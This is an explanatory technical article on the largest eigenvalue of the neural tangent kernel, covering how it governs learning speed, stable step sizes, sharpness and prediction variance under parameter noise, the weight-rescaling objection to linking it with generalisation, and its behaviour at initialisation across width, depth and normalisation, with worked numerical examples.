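# The largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel during training, and what it says about generalisation and the onset of learning

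## What is the neural tangent kernel, and what does its largest eigenvalue describe?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps so that the network's outputs on a set of example inputs come closer to known targets. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to these changes. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to explain how extremely wide networks learn. Researchers also compute it for networks of ordinary size, where it changes during training.

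The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ_max, is the squared sensitivity of the combination of outputs that responds most strongly to changes in the parameters. It sets the speed of the fastest part of learning and, near a good fit, the largest step that gradient descent can take without diverging. It is much less clear whether λ_max is also related to how well a network handles new inputs.

### From parameters to predictions

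Write w for the list of p parameters, f(x; w) for the output on an input x, and f for the vector of outputs on n chosen inputs. The Jacobian J is the table of all the derivatives of those outputs. It has n rows and p columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as parameter j changes, so row i is the gradient of output i. When the parameters move by a small amount δ, the outputs move by roughly Jδ. (A network with several outputs per input, such as one score for each of ten classes, gets one row for every pair of input and output.)

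The NTK is

Θ = JJᵀ.

The kernel's entry in row i and column k is the inner product of the gradients of outputs i and k, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If it is large and positive, a step that raises output i also raises output k, so training on one input carries over to the other. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the gradients, and their sum is the trace.

Two inputs and two parameters are enough for an example. Take the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then, with each inner bracket a row,

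J = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and Θ = [[5, 4], [4, 5]].

The 5 is 2² + 1², and the 4 is 2·1 + 1·2.

Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes its direction. An eigenvector of Θ is a nonzero vector v that Θ only scales, so that Θv = λv, and the scale factor λ is its eigenvalue. Here Θ maps (1, 1) to (9, 9) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 9 and 1. Because Θ is symmetric, it has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and any vector of n outputs is a sum of multiples of them.

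An eigenvector v of Θ also gives the weights for a combination of the predictions. Scaled to length one, (1, 1) gives the sum of the two predictions divided by √2, and (1, −1) gives their difference divided by √2. The gradient of such a combination with respect to the parameters is Jᵀv, and its squared length is vᵀJJᵀv = λ. So no eigenvalue of Θ is negative, and λ_max belongs to the combination with the longest gradient. If random noise is added to the parameters, λ_max is also, to first order, the variance of that combination per unit of noise variance. In the example, the squared gradient length is 9 for the scaled sum and 1 for the scaled difference. The trace is 10, so the effective rank, which is the trace divided by λ_max, is about 1.1, meaning that nearly all the sensitivity to the parameters lies in one direction.

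The same lopsidedness appears with real data. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 MNIST images of handwritten digits, using a network of width 10,000. Divided by the number of inputs, they were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The top eigenvector was almost constant across the images, so the network most readily moved all its predictions up or down together. The size of the gap depends on the set-up. It grew about tenfold when they strengthened the network's bias terms, the constant offsets in each layer.

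### How the eigenvalues set the speed of learning

Take the squared loss L = ‖f − y‖²/2n, where y is the vector of targets, and write r = f − y for the residual. By the chain rule the gradient of L is Jᵀr/n. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves the parameters at the rate dw/dt = −Jᵀr/n. The outputs then move at the rate J·dw/dt, and since the targets stay put,

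dr/dt = −Θr/n.

Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey*, derive this equation for any model whose output is differentiable in its parameters. They omit the factor 1/n, which only changes the unit of time. The parameters do not appear explicitly in the equation, and at a given instant the architecture affects the change in the training outputs only through Θ.

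Now split the residual into its components along the eigenvectors, cᵢ = vᵢᵀr. If Θ stays constant, the components do not interact, and each one decays on its own:

cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0)·exp(−λᵢt/n).

Suppose the targets in the two-input example are 3 and 1, so their mean and difference are both 2, and both parameters start at zero. The error in the mean decays at rate 9/2 and the error in the difference at rate 1/2. At time 1 the predictions are about 2.37 and 1.58. Their mean is 1.98, which is almost right, but their difference is only 0.79, less than half the difference between the targets.

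A large λ_max speeds up the decay of only one component of the residual, so it helps little if the targets differ from the starting outputs mainly in other directions. Golikov and colleagues show that if the smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive number throughout training, the residual shrinks at least exponentially, which guarantees an eventual perfect fit even when Θ changes. Jacot and colleagues infer from the decay formula that if the directions with small eigenvalues carry mostly noise, stopping early keeps the useful part of the fit and leaves the noise out.

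When Θ changes during training, the exponential formula fails, but the equation for dr/dt still holds at each moment with the current Θ.

### Curvature, step size and the Fisher matrix

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, measures how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. Differentiating Jᵀr/n once more gives

Hessian = JᵀJ/n + (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ∇²fᵢ.

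The sum weights the curvature of each output by its residual. It is zero when the network fits its data exactly or when the outputs are linear in the parameters. The remaining term, JᵀJ/n, is called the Gauss–Newton matrix. It is p × p while Θ is n × n, but JᵀJ and Θ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. If Θv = λv for a non-zero λ, multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives JᵀJ(Jᵀv) = λ(Jᵀv), so Jᵀv is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue. *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) gives the argument in the other direction, from JᵀJ to Θ, and notes that it does not require Θ to stay fixed. Near a good fit under squared loss, the sharpness is therefore close to λ_max/n, the normalised largest eigenvalue.

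At zero training loss, λ_max/n equals the sharpness exactly. Away from zero loss there is no general guarantee that the two are close, though the measurements are encouraging. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) proved in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* that for a two-layer linear network on suitably whitened inputs, λ_max/n equals ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², where each term is the square of the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. On three image datasets, this sum got closer to the measured sharpness as training went on. For nonlinear networks, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) report in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the Gauss–Newton matrix tends to dominate the Hessian in practice.

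The limit on the step size follows from the same algebra. One step of ordinary gradient descent with step size η replaces r by (I − ηΘ/n)r, which multiplies the component along vᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ/n. That factor has size below one for every component only if

η < 2n/λ_max.

For a model linear in its parameters this is exact, and for a network it is an approximation that holds near a good fit. In the two-input example λ_max/n is 4.5 and the limit is 2/4.5, or 0.44. With η = 0.4 both components shrink by a fifth per step, and the error in the mean flips sign each time. With η = 0.5 the error in the mean grows by a quarter per step and is nine times its original size after ten steps, although the error in the difference goes on shrinking nicely. (Real networks that reach the limit tend to hover near it instead of diverging, as Cohen and colleagues found.)

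A single large eigenvalue therefore slows learning along the other eigenvectors by limiting the step size. For the MNIST kernel above, the limit is about 44, and a step of that size removes less than 5% of the error along the second eigenvector.

JᵀJ/n is also the Fisher information matrix used in statistics, which measures how much a model's predicted probabilities change when its parameters change. To see this, we can treat the network's output f as the mean of a Gaussian with variance one. The gradient of the log-probability of a label y is then (y − f)∇f, and multiplying this vector by its own transpose gives (y − f)²∇f∇fᵀ. If we average over labels drawn from the model, (y − f)² averages to one, which leaves ∇f∇fᵀ. Averaging this over the inputs gives JᵀJ/n.

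Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix in the same month that the NTK paper appeared. They used the matrix's "dual", which is Θ/n, as the later *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) makes explicit. For a regression network, the largest Fisher eigenvalue is therefore λ_max/n. Some papers include the factor n in the kernel and others leave it out, so the eigenvalues they report can differ by that factor.

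### Why cross-entropy is different

Most classifiers turn their output scores into probabilities and minimise the cross-entropy instead of the squared loss. The cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. Θ still determines how the outputs change, but it multiplies the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs instead of the residual. The relation between Θ and the sharpness also gains an extra factor.

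With two classes and a single score per input, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. The Gauss–Newton matrix becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ.

With more classes, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ replaces p(1 − p). *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) gives the general case, in which the non-zero eigenvalues are those of CΘCᵀ (divided by n in the normalisation used here), where C is the square root of the loss's second derivative. For the squared loss, C is the identity. The Fisher matrix of a classifier contains the same factor, so its non-zero eigenvalues also differ from those of Θ.

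The factor is at most 1/4, at p = 0.5, and it falls towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident. In the two-input example, with p = 0.5 on both inputs, the largest Gauss–Newton eigenvalue is 4.5/4, or about 1.1. If λ_max doubles to 9 while p rises to 0.99 on both inputs, that eigenvalue falls to 9 × 0.0099, or about 0.09, so the loss surface becomes more than twelve times flatter.

Cohen and colleagues observed this divergence in real networks. They trained one network to separate aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and another on all ten of its classes. In both runs they tracked the sharpness and the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ/n, which omits the extra factor and equals λ_max/n. Late in training the sharpness dropped while λ_max/n kept climbing. Their explanation is that once a network classifies most examples correctly, it can lower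 the loss further just by scaling up its last layer, which pushes every p towards one.

*Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) proves the limiting case, in which the largest Hessian eigenvalue goes to zero as the predicted probabilities approach the labels. The proof bounds the Gauss–Newton matrix by the product of the shrinking factor and the squared size of J, so λ_max can grow provided that it grows more slowly than the factor shrinks. Falling sharpness in a classifier is therefore not evidence that λ_max is falling, and λ_max has to be measured separately.

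### When the kernel stands still

Jacot and colleagues made the NTK famous by proving that it stays constant during training in an infinite-width limit. They considered fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights, a smooth activation function and a factor of one over the square root of the width in front of each layer, and let the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another. In that limit, Θ at the start of training is no longer random and depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. It then keeps its starting value over any fixed stretch of training time, under squared loss among others. The decay formula is therefore exact, and λ_max is a constant that one can compute before training begins.

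Golikov and colleagues explain why the kernel freezes using a network with one hidden layer of m units, f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢφ(uᵢx), where φ is the activation function. Every weight starts at a size of about one, and training changes it by an amount of order 1/√m. Each change shifts the output by only about 1/m, but the changes across all m units add up to a shift that does not vanish as m grows. Each hidden unit barely changes, so the kernel, which is an average over these units, barely changes either. The argument fails at a fixed step size if the factor 1/√m is removed and the output weights start at about 1/√m instead, as is usual in practice, because training then changes those weights by an amount of order one.

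In the original experiments, the kernel of a network of width 500 had "inflated" after 200 steps of training, while the kernel at width 10,000 had hardly changed. Narrower networks also fitted their targets faster, which Jacot and colleagues tentatively attributed to the inflation, because doubling the kernel has the same effect as doubling the step size.

Researchers speak of the lazy regime when Θ stays almost fixed during training, and of the feature-learning regime when it changes substantially. (The gradients in the rows of J act as the features by which the network compares inputs, and in the lazy regime those features are frozen.) Width is only one road to laziness. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced it to the scale of the outputs and gave a criterion for the squared loss. Training is lazy when

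‖r‖ · ‖∇²f‖ / ‖J‖²

is much smaller than one at the start. The denominator ‖J‖² is λ_max. A network is lazy, in other words, if its outputs are so sensitive to the parameters that it can remove the whole residual before the curvature of f has had time to alter J. Multiplying the outputs by a large constant does the trick for almost any model whose output starts at zero.

Lazy training works poorly for image classifiers, at least with standard architectures. Chizat and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, using widened convolutional networks. VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training, while a ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. The lazy networks also did badly on their training data, so part of the gap comes from failing to fit that data in the time allowed. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to a badly spread set of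 eigenvalues.

With cross-entropy loss and labels of exactly zero or one, no finite score minimises the loss, so the scores and eventually the parameters keep growing. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that if training goes on long enough, the kernel of a finite network then departs from its infinite-width limit by an amount that does not shrink with width. This is consistent with the 2018 theorem, which holds for a fixed training time as the width grows. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found that the kernel of a wide network stays nearly constant if training penalises distance from the starting parameters or uses targets that give every class some positive probability.

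It therefore makes sense to look for changes in λ_max in networks of finite width, or in networks whose scaling keeps them out of the lazy regime at any width. The best-known such scaling is μP, which adjusts the output scale and the step size with width so that the features keep changing. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) compared μP with the scaling of Jacot and colleagues. Under the latter, the change in λ_max during training shrinks towards zero as the width grows, whereas under μP λ_max changes at every width. The μP runs also show why λ_max should not be inferred from the sharpness. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the sharpness followed almost the same curve at all widths, while the gap in λ_max between narrower networks and one of width 4,096 grew roughly with the square of the training time.

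## Why does the largest eigenvalue measure how much predictions vary under parameter noise?

Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise, with mean zero and variance σ², to every parameter of a network. Each draw of the noise slightly changes the predictions on the same n inputs, so many draws produce a cloud of predictions around the original ones. When the noise is small, Θ determines the cloud's shape, and the variance in its widest direction is proportional to λ_max.

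### From noisy parameters to noisy predictions

Write ε for the vector of noise. If the noise is small, the outputs respond to it linearly:

f(w + ε) ≈ f(w) + Jε.

The noise averages to zero, so to this order the average prediction stays where it was. The covariance matrix of the predictions, which has their variances on the diagonal and the covariances of pairs elsewhere, is the average of (Jε)(Jε)ᵀ = JεεᵀJᵀ. Only εεᵀ is random here, and its average is σ²I because the noise terms are independent with variance σ². Therefore

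Cov(f) = J(σ²I)Jᵀ = σ²Θ.

The variances of the n predictions add up to σ² times the trace. A weighted combination vᵀf has variance σ²vᵀΘv. To find the largest variance for weights of length one, write v as a sum of the eigenvectors with coefficients aᵢ, whose squares add up to one. Then

Var(vᵀf) = σ²(a₁²λ₁ + … + aₙ²λₙ),

which is σ² times a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is largest when v is the top eigenvector, and there it equals σ²λ_max. (We have to fix the length of v, since doubling the weights would quadruple the variance without any change in the network.)

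In the two-input example, where Θ = [[5, 4], [4, 5]], parameter noise with σ = 0.1 gives each prediction a variance of 0.05, and the two predictions have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum divided by √2 has variance 0.09, and their difference divided by √2 has variance 0.01. If the model fits its targets exactly, the noise raises the squared loss on average by the total variance divided by 2n, which is 0.10/4 = 0.025. Variation in the sum, which lies along the top eigenvector, accounts for nine tenths of that rise.

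The derivation uses only the mean and covariance of the noise, so the noise need not be Gaussian. Arpit (2025), in *TPV*, allows any covariance matrix and studies the variance averaged over inputs. For independent noise, this average is σ² tr(Θ)/n. It can be small while σ²λ_max is large, if most of the variance lies in one combination of many predictions. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) uses λ_max, written as the largest squared length of the gradient of any unit-length combination of outputs across all inputs and classes.

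The top eigenvector is the pattern in which parameter noise moves the predictions most. Predictions whose entries have the same sign rise and fall together, and those whose entries have opposite signs move in opposite directions. With the MNIST kernel of Jacot and colleagues, noise with σ = 0.1 would shift all 512 predictions up or down together by about 0.021, while the shift along the second eigenvector would typically be only about 0.003 per prediction.

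Such movement does not always change a classifier's predicted probabilities. If the classifier has one score per class and noise raises all the scores for an image equally, the probabilities stay the same, but Θ still includes the full change in the scores.

### Average noise and the worst perturbation

λ_max also answers a question about the worst case. If someone may choose any perturbation δ of length ρ, the outputs move by at most ρ√λ_max. The worst choice points along Jᵀv, where v is the top eigenvector. In the example this means changing both parameters by the same amount.

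Random noise rarely points in the worst direction. With p parameters, the noise has a length of about σ√p, but only about 1/p of its squared length lies along that direction. Typical noise moves the outputs by about σ times the square root of the trace, while the worst perturbation of the same length moves them by σ√(pλ_max), which is larger by a factor of √(p/effective rank). This factor is 1.3 in the two-parameter example and about 316 for a network with a million parameters and an effective rank of 10.

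*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) makes the same distinction for the training loss. Its average-case sharpness is the expected rise in loss under Gaussian noise of variance σ², and its worst-case sharpness is the largest rise within a radius ρ. When the model fits the data exactly under squared loss, small perturbations raise the loss by σ²·trace/2n on average and by ρ²λ_max/2n at worst. So λ_max measures how much random noise changes one combination of the predictions, or how much a worst-case perturbation changes all of them, while the total effect of random noise depends on the trace.

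### When the linear approximation fails

A network with two parameters is enough to show the error. Let f = uv, which is a linear network with one hidden unit and the single input 1. Its Jacobian is [v, u], so Θ is the single number u² + v², and this is also λ_max. Adding noise gives

(u + ε₁)(v + ε₂) = uv + vε₁ + uε₂ + ε₁ε₂.

The two middle terms have variance σ²(u² + v²), which matches the identity, and the last term adds σ⁴. At u = v = 1 with σ = 0.1, the variance is 0.0201 instead of 0.02. At u = v = 0, λ_max is zero but the output still varies, entirely because of the last term, which the linear approximation drops.

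For a general network the second-order term of output i is ½εᵀ(∇²fᵢ)ε. It shifts the average prediction by σ²/2 times the trace of ∇²fᵢ, and it adds to the variance at order σ⁴, as do third-order terms. The shift in the average also changes the loss. To order σ², the expected rise in the squared loss is

σ²·trace(Θ)/2n + (σ²/2n) Σᵢ rᵢ·trace(∇²fᵢ).

The second part comes from the residual term of the Hessian, so it is zero at an exact fit and in the two-input example. Away from a minimum it can be negative and can outweigh the first part, in which case noise lowers the loss on average.

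The linear approximation needs the noise's standard deviation σ to be small compared with the typical weight, however wide the network is. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) shows that very wide networks stay close to their linear approximation as they train, but that result depends on the weights changing very little, as they do in lazy training, and noise of fixed variance does not shrink with width. If we add noise δᵢ to aᵢ and εᵢ to uᵢ in the earlier network f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢφ(uᵢx), the products of the two noises contribute the term (1/√m) Σ δᵢεᵢφ′(uᵢx)x. Its variance is of order σ⁴ at every width m, while that of the linear part is of order σ².

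Arpit checked the approximation with a different kind of disturbance, retraining fitted networks on targets with added noise. On synthetic data with a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the measured variance of the wider networks closely followed a formula based on the linear approximation, while the narrow networks deviated more. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the networks moved too far from their starting point for the approximation to hold, and the variance on the training inputs approached that of the label noise because the networks had fitted the noise.

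### Variance between trained networks

In statistics, the variance of a model's predictions usually means how much they would differ if one retrained the model with another random start or training set. Arpit calls this global variance and distinguishes it from local variance, which comes from adding noise to the parameters of a single trained network.

The difference can reverse the role of the eigenvalues. Suppose the targets carry random errors of variance s² and the model in the two-input example fits them exactly. Fitting an error along vᵢ requires moving the parameters by that error divided by √λᵢ, so the parameters move more when the eigenvalue is small. For new inputs whose two coordinates are uncorrelated with mean square one, the predictions then have variance s²(1/9 + 1), or about 1.1s², and nine tenths of it comes from the smaller eigenvalue. Arpit's formula for label noise in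 nonlinear networks is also a sum of terms divided by the eigenvalues of Θ.

Predictions also vary between random starts, for a different reason. In very wide networks, a separate kernel, built from the outputs rather than their gradients, gives the covariance of the outputs at the start of training. At finite width, Θ also differs from one start to the next. *Dynamics of finite width Kernel and prediction fluctuations* (2024) finds that in deep networks with strong feature learning, this variation in the kernels can build up greatly from layer to layer. The noise identity takes the Θ of one particular network as given, so it does not account for differences in Θ between starts.

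Arpit proved that the average prediction variances on training and new inputs converge as the width and the number of inputs grow. In 324 synthetic configurations with 1,000 training inputs, the two variances matched closely over more than five orders of magnitude, even in networks of width one. They did not match closely with ten training inputs. The match was just as good for networks with large generalisation gaps, so a close match is not evidence that a network generalises. These measurements concern the average variance, which corresponds to the trace, so they do not show whether λ_max is also similar on training and new inputs.

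### Error bars from the same kernel

Some Bayesian methods use this calculation to put error bars on a network's predictions. The Laplace approximation treats the trained parameters w as the centre of a Gaussian distribution over plausible parameters. Its linearised version replaces the network by f(w) + J(w′ − w), where w′ is a draw from that distribution. If each parameter has prior variance α² (its variance before the data are used), the predictions have prior covariance α²Θ, which is the noise identity with α in place of σ. *Fast Adaptation with Linearized Neural Networks* (2021) calls the resulting kernel the finite NTK and computes it at the trained parameters.

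The data then narrow the distribution. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) showed that this step amounts to Gaussian process regression, a standard method that conditions a joint Gaussian distribution over predictions on the observed targets. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) gives the same result with Θ as the kernel. If the targets carry Gaussian noise of variance s², the variance along vᵢ falls from α²λᵢ to

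α²λᵢs² / (α²λᵢ + s²).

With α = s = 1, the variances in the two-input example fall from 9 and 1 to 0.9 and 0.5. The variance along the top eigenvector is still the larger of the two, but it is now only 1.8 times the other instead of nine times, because the data most tightly constrain the combination of predictions that is most sensitive to the parameters. *Bayes without Underfitting* (2024) bounds the variance at each training input using the largest and smallest singular values of J, which are the square roots of the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Θ.

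These error bars do not estimate how much retrained networks would disagree. Plenk and colleagues found that the Laplace covariance was always larger than the approximate spread of very wide classifiers trained from different random starts.

### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) describes the most serious problem with using λ_max to draw conclusions about generalisation. The activation function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive factor c multiplies its output by c. If we multiply the weights of one layer by c and divide those of the next by c, the network therefore makes exactly the same predictions on every input and has the same test error.

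The gradients do change. Those for the first layer shrink by a factor of c, and those for the second grow by c. If Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the contributions of the two layers to the kernel, rescaling turns Θ₁ + Θ₂ into

Θ₁/c² + c²Θ₂.

As long as either contribution is non-zero, a suitable c makes λ_max as large as one likes.

For f = uv, setting u = v = 1 gives an output of 1 and a λ_max of 2. Setting u = 10 and v = 0.1 gives the same output but a λ_max of 100.01. Under parameter noise with σ = 0.1, the output's standard deviation is 0.14 for the first network and 1 for the second. The noise identity is correct for both, and the second network is more fragile, but this fragility comes from how its weights represent the function. The choice of weights can even change which of two functions has the larger λ_max. A network with u = v = √3 outputs 3 and has a λ_max of 6, which is larger than the first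 network's and much smaller than the second's.

Dinh and colleagues showed that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. Under squared loss, the same holds for λ_max at an exact fit, and the formula with Θ₁ and Θ₂ extends the result to every other point. For f = uv, there is a limit to how far λ_max can be lowered, because u² + v² is never less than 2|uv|. Other parametrisations remove such limits. Weight normalisation, for instance, writes a weight vector as a length times the direction of a second vector, so stretching the second vector changes the gradients with respect to it without changing the function.

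The objection has practical consequences for error bars. Batch normalisation rescales the signal inside a network to a standard size, which cancels the scale of the weights just before it. In *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) proved that halving those weights quadruples the variance of a linearised Laplace approximation over them, if the other parameters stay fixed and the assumed noise in the targets is small. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, can therefore inflate the error bars without changing the network's predictions.

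### Replies to the objection

Arpit answers that real disturbances act on the actual weights. Rounding every weight to a grid of spacing d adds noise of variance about d²/12, which changes the predictions of a badly scaled network more. This is a good reason to use λ_max to measure robustness to noise of a fixed size. The argument is weaker for floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors are roughly proportional to the weight, and it doesn't explain why the network should do worse on new data when its weights are not disturbed.

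Training also cannot reach every scaling. Gradient flow on f = uv keeps u² − v² constant, so it cannot move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). More generally, as Singh and colleagues recount, gradient flow keeps the layers of a linear network balanced if they start balanced, and weight decay pushes unbalanced layers towards balance. Comparing λ_max between runs with the same architecture and starting scale is therefore safer than Dinh's examples suggest. This argument does not make comparisons across architectures or starting scales any safer.

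A more direct repair is to change the noise. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplied a measure of flatness by the squared size of the weights, which cancels the rescaling of whole layers. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that one can also rescale single neurons, which can still change such measures. Scaling the noise to each individual weight deals with both cases. If weight wⱼ receives noise with standard deviation σ|wⱼ|, the covariance of the predictions becomes σ²K, where

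K = J diag(w)² Jᵀ.

Kim and colleagues named K the connectivity tangent kernel. Its entries depend on the gradients only through the products wⱼ·∂f/∂wⱼ. A rescaling that preserves the function multiplies wⱼ by some factor and divides ∂f/∂wⱼ by the same factor, so K and its eigenvalues stay the same. For f = uv, K is 2u²v², which equals 2 at both (u, v) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

Kim and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the weights before its batch-normalisation layers by a constant and measured the traces of the two kernels:

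| Factor applied to the weights | Trace of Θ | Trace of K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.7 million | 14,515 |
| 1 | 6.2 million | 14,518 |
| 2 | 3.3 million | 14,517 |
| 4 | 2.6 million | 14,518 |

They did not report λ_max, but the proof covers every eigenvalue of K. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) derives the matching result for the loss. Under small weight-scaled noise, the expected rise in loss divided by σ² tends to half the trace of a Hessian scaled in the same way.

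The repair has costs. The top eigenvalue of K no longer sets the speed of learning or the largest stable step, since ordinary gradient descent acts through Θ. A weight of zero receives no noise at all, so at u = 0 and v = 10 the kernel K is zero, although changing u by 0.1 would move the output by 1. And K is protected only against rescaling weights one by one. Take f = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ with (u₁, u₂) = (v₁, v₂) = (1, 0), and rotate both pairs by 45 degrees, so that all four weights become 1/√2. The output is still 1 and λ_max is still 2, but K drops from 2 to 1. (In very wide networks with standard Gaussian starting weights the choice makes no difference at the start of training. Kim and colleagues proved that K and Θ then have the same limit.)

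Another approach describes a ReLU network by the products of the weights along each path from input to output, which do not change under rescaling. For u·ReLU(vx + b) these products are uv and ub. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) notes that a kernel built from the derivatives of these products with respect to the weights still changes under rescaling. At b = 0, its first entry is again u² + v². *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) instead maps distributions over weights into the space of path products and signs, and compares them there to get guarantees on test error that rescaling does not change. But this space is very large, since a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 100 units has a million paths from each input coordinate to each output.

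## Where does the largest eigenvalue start, and what makes it grow?

Before training, λ_max is usually much larger than the other eigenvalues of Θ, and the gap grows with the number of inputs. Training changes λ_max by changing the weights. In solvable models, λ_max rises when the weights have to grow for the outputs to reach their targets.

### One large eigenvalue before the first step

Suppose every diagonal entry of Θ equals a and every other entry equals b. The vector of ones is then an eigenvector with eigenvalue

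a + (n − 1)b,

and every vector whose entries sum to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue a − b. In the two-input example a is 5 and b is 4, which gives 9 and 1. With the same a and b and a thousand inputs, λ_max would be 4,001 and the other 999 eigenvalues would still be 1. If b is positive, λ_max grows in proportion to n, while the effective rank never exceeds a/b.

The kernels of wide random networks come close to this pattern. For a pair of inputs, each layer adds to Θ the inner product of its incoming activations times the inner product of the gradients backpropagated to it. ReLU activations are never negative, so their inner product is positive even when the two inputs have nothing in common. Biases have a similar effect. The derivative of the output with respect to the output bias is 1 for every input, so this bias adds the same positive amount to every entry of the kernel.

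*Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* gives the formula a + (n − 1)b for the largest eigenvalue in wide networks with Gaussian weights and independent Gaussian inputs, and shows how to compute a and b layer by layer. The result holds only if the network has biases or an activation function whose average over a Gaussian input is not zero. In a tanh network without biases, b is zero to leading order, and the largest eigenvalue may no longer be an outlier. A network with several outputs has one outlier per output.

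The top eigenvector of Θ is therefore close to uniform, as Jacot and colleagues saw on MNIST. Multiplying a uniform vector by Jᵀ gives the average gradient over the inputs, up to scale. *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) proved that these average gradients, one per output, are the top eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix in the limit of large width.

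The overall distribution of eigenvalues does not necessarily determine λ_max. *Eigenvalue Distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Quadratic Scaling* (Benigni and Paquette, 2025) derives that distribution for a random two-layer network with about as many parameters as inputs. The part of the kernel that comes from the output weights has a rank of only about √n, where n is the number of inputs, so it can produce outliers without changing the limiting distribution. The paper does not analyse those outliers.

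### Width and depth

The effect of width on λ_max depends on whether the weights are scaled through their initial variance or by a separate factor. In the usual parametrisation, the weights start with a variance of about 1/m in a layer of width m. The inner product of two sets of activations is a sum over m units, so λ_max grows in proportion to both n and m. Jacot and colleagues instead write each weight as a standard Gaussian variable divided by √m. This makes each gradient smaller by a factor of √m, and λ_max then depends on n but not on m, as *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* shows. Both parametrisations describe the same random functions, so the difference in λ_max is another case of the rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues raised.

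Every layer adds a term to a and b, so λ_max tends to increase with depth unless the terms shrink. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2020) shows that in very deep networks of infinite width with tanh-like activations, how λ_max changes with depth depends on χ, the factor by which each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs. The variances of the starting weights and biases determine χ. In the table, D is the depth and q is the variance of the signal that enters a unit.

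| Phase | λ_max at large depth | λ_max divided by the other eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered (χ < 1) | approaches a constant times n | grows exponentially with depth |
| Critical (χ = 1) | about (n + 2)qD/3 | approaches (n + 2)/2 |
| Chaotic (χ > 1) | grows exponentially with depth | approaches 1 |

In the ordered phase, any two inputs become more similar as they pass through the layers, so all entries of Θ approach the same number and all eigenvalues but one approach zero. In the chaotic phase, even similar inputs become less alike, and the diagonal entries grow exponentially with depth while the others stay bounded. λ_max then becomes very large, but the other eigenvalues become similarly large.

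Losing the outlier is a bad sign for generalisation here. When Θ is nearly a multiple of the identity, fitting one input barely changes the network's predictions on any other. Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and those deep in the chaotic phase classified every training image correctly but only about 10% of the test images, which is chance level.

These numbers depend on the architecture. For ReLU networks at the critical point, the ratio in the last column is (n + 3)/3. Xiao and colleagues found that skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make all entries of the kernel grow exponentially with depth but don't change the ratio. Average pooling over d positions in an image makes the ratio about d times larger at the critical point, because it shrinks the other eigenvalues and barely changes λ_max.

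### Normalisation

The top eigenvector moves all predictions together, so subtracting the average prediction from each output removes it. A parameter change that shifts every output equally then has no effect. In the two-input example, the kernel becomes [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], and λ_max drops from 9 to 1.

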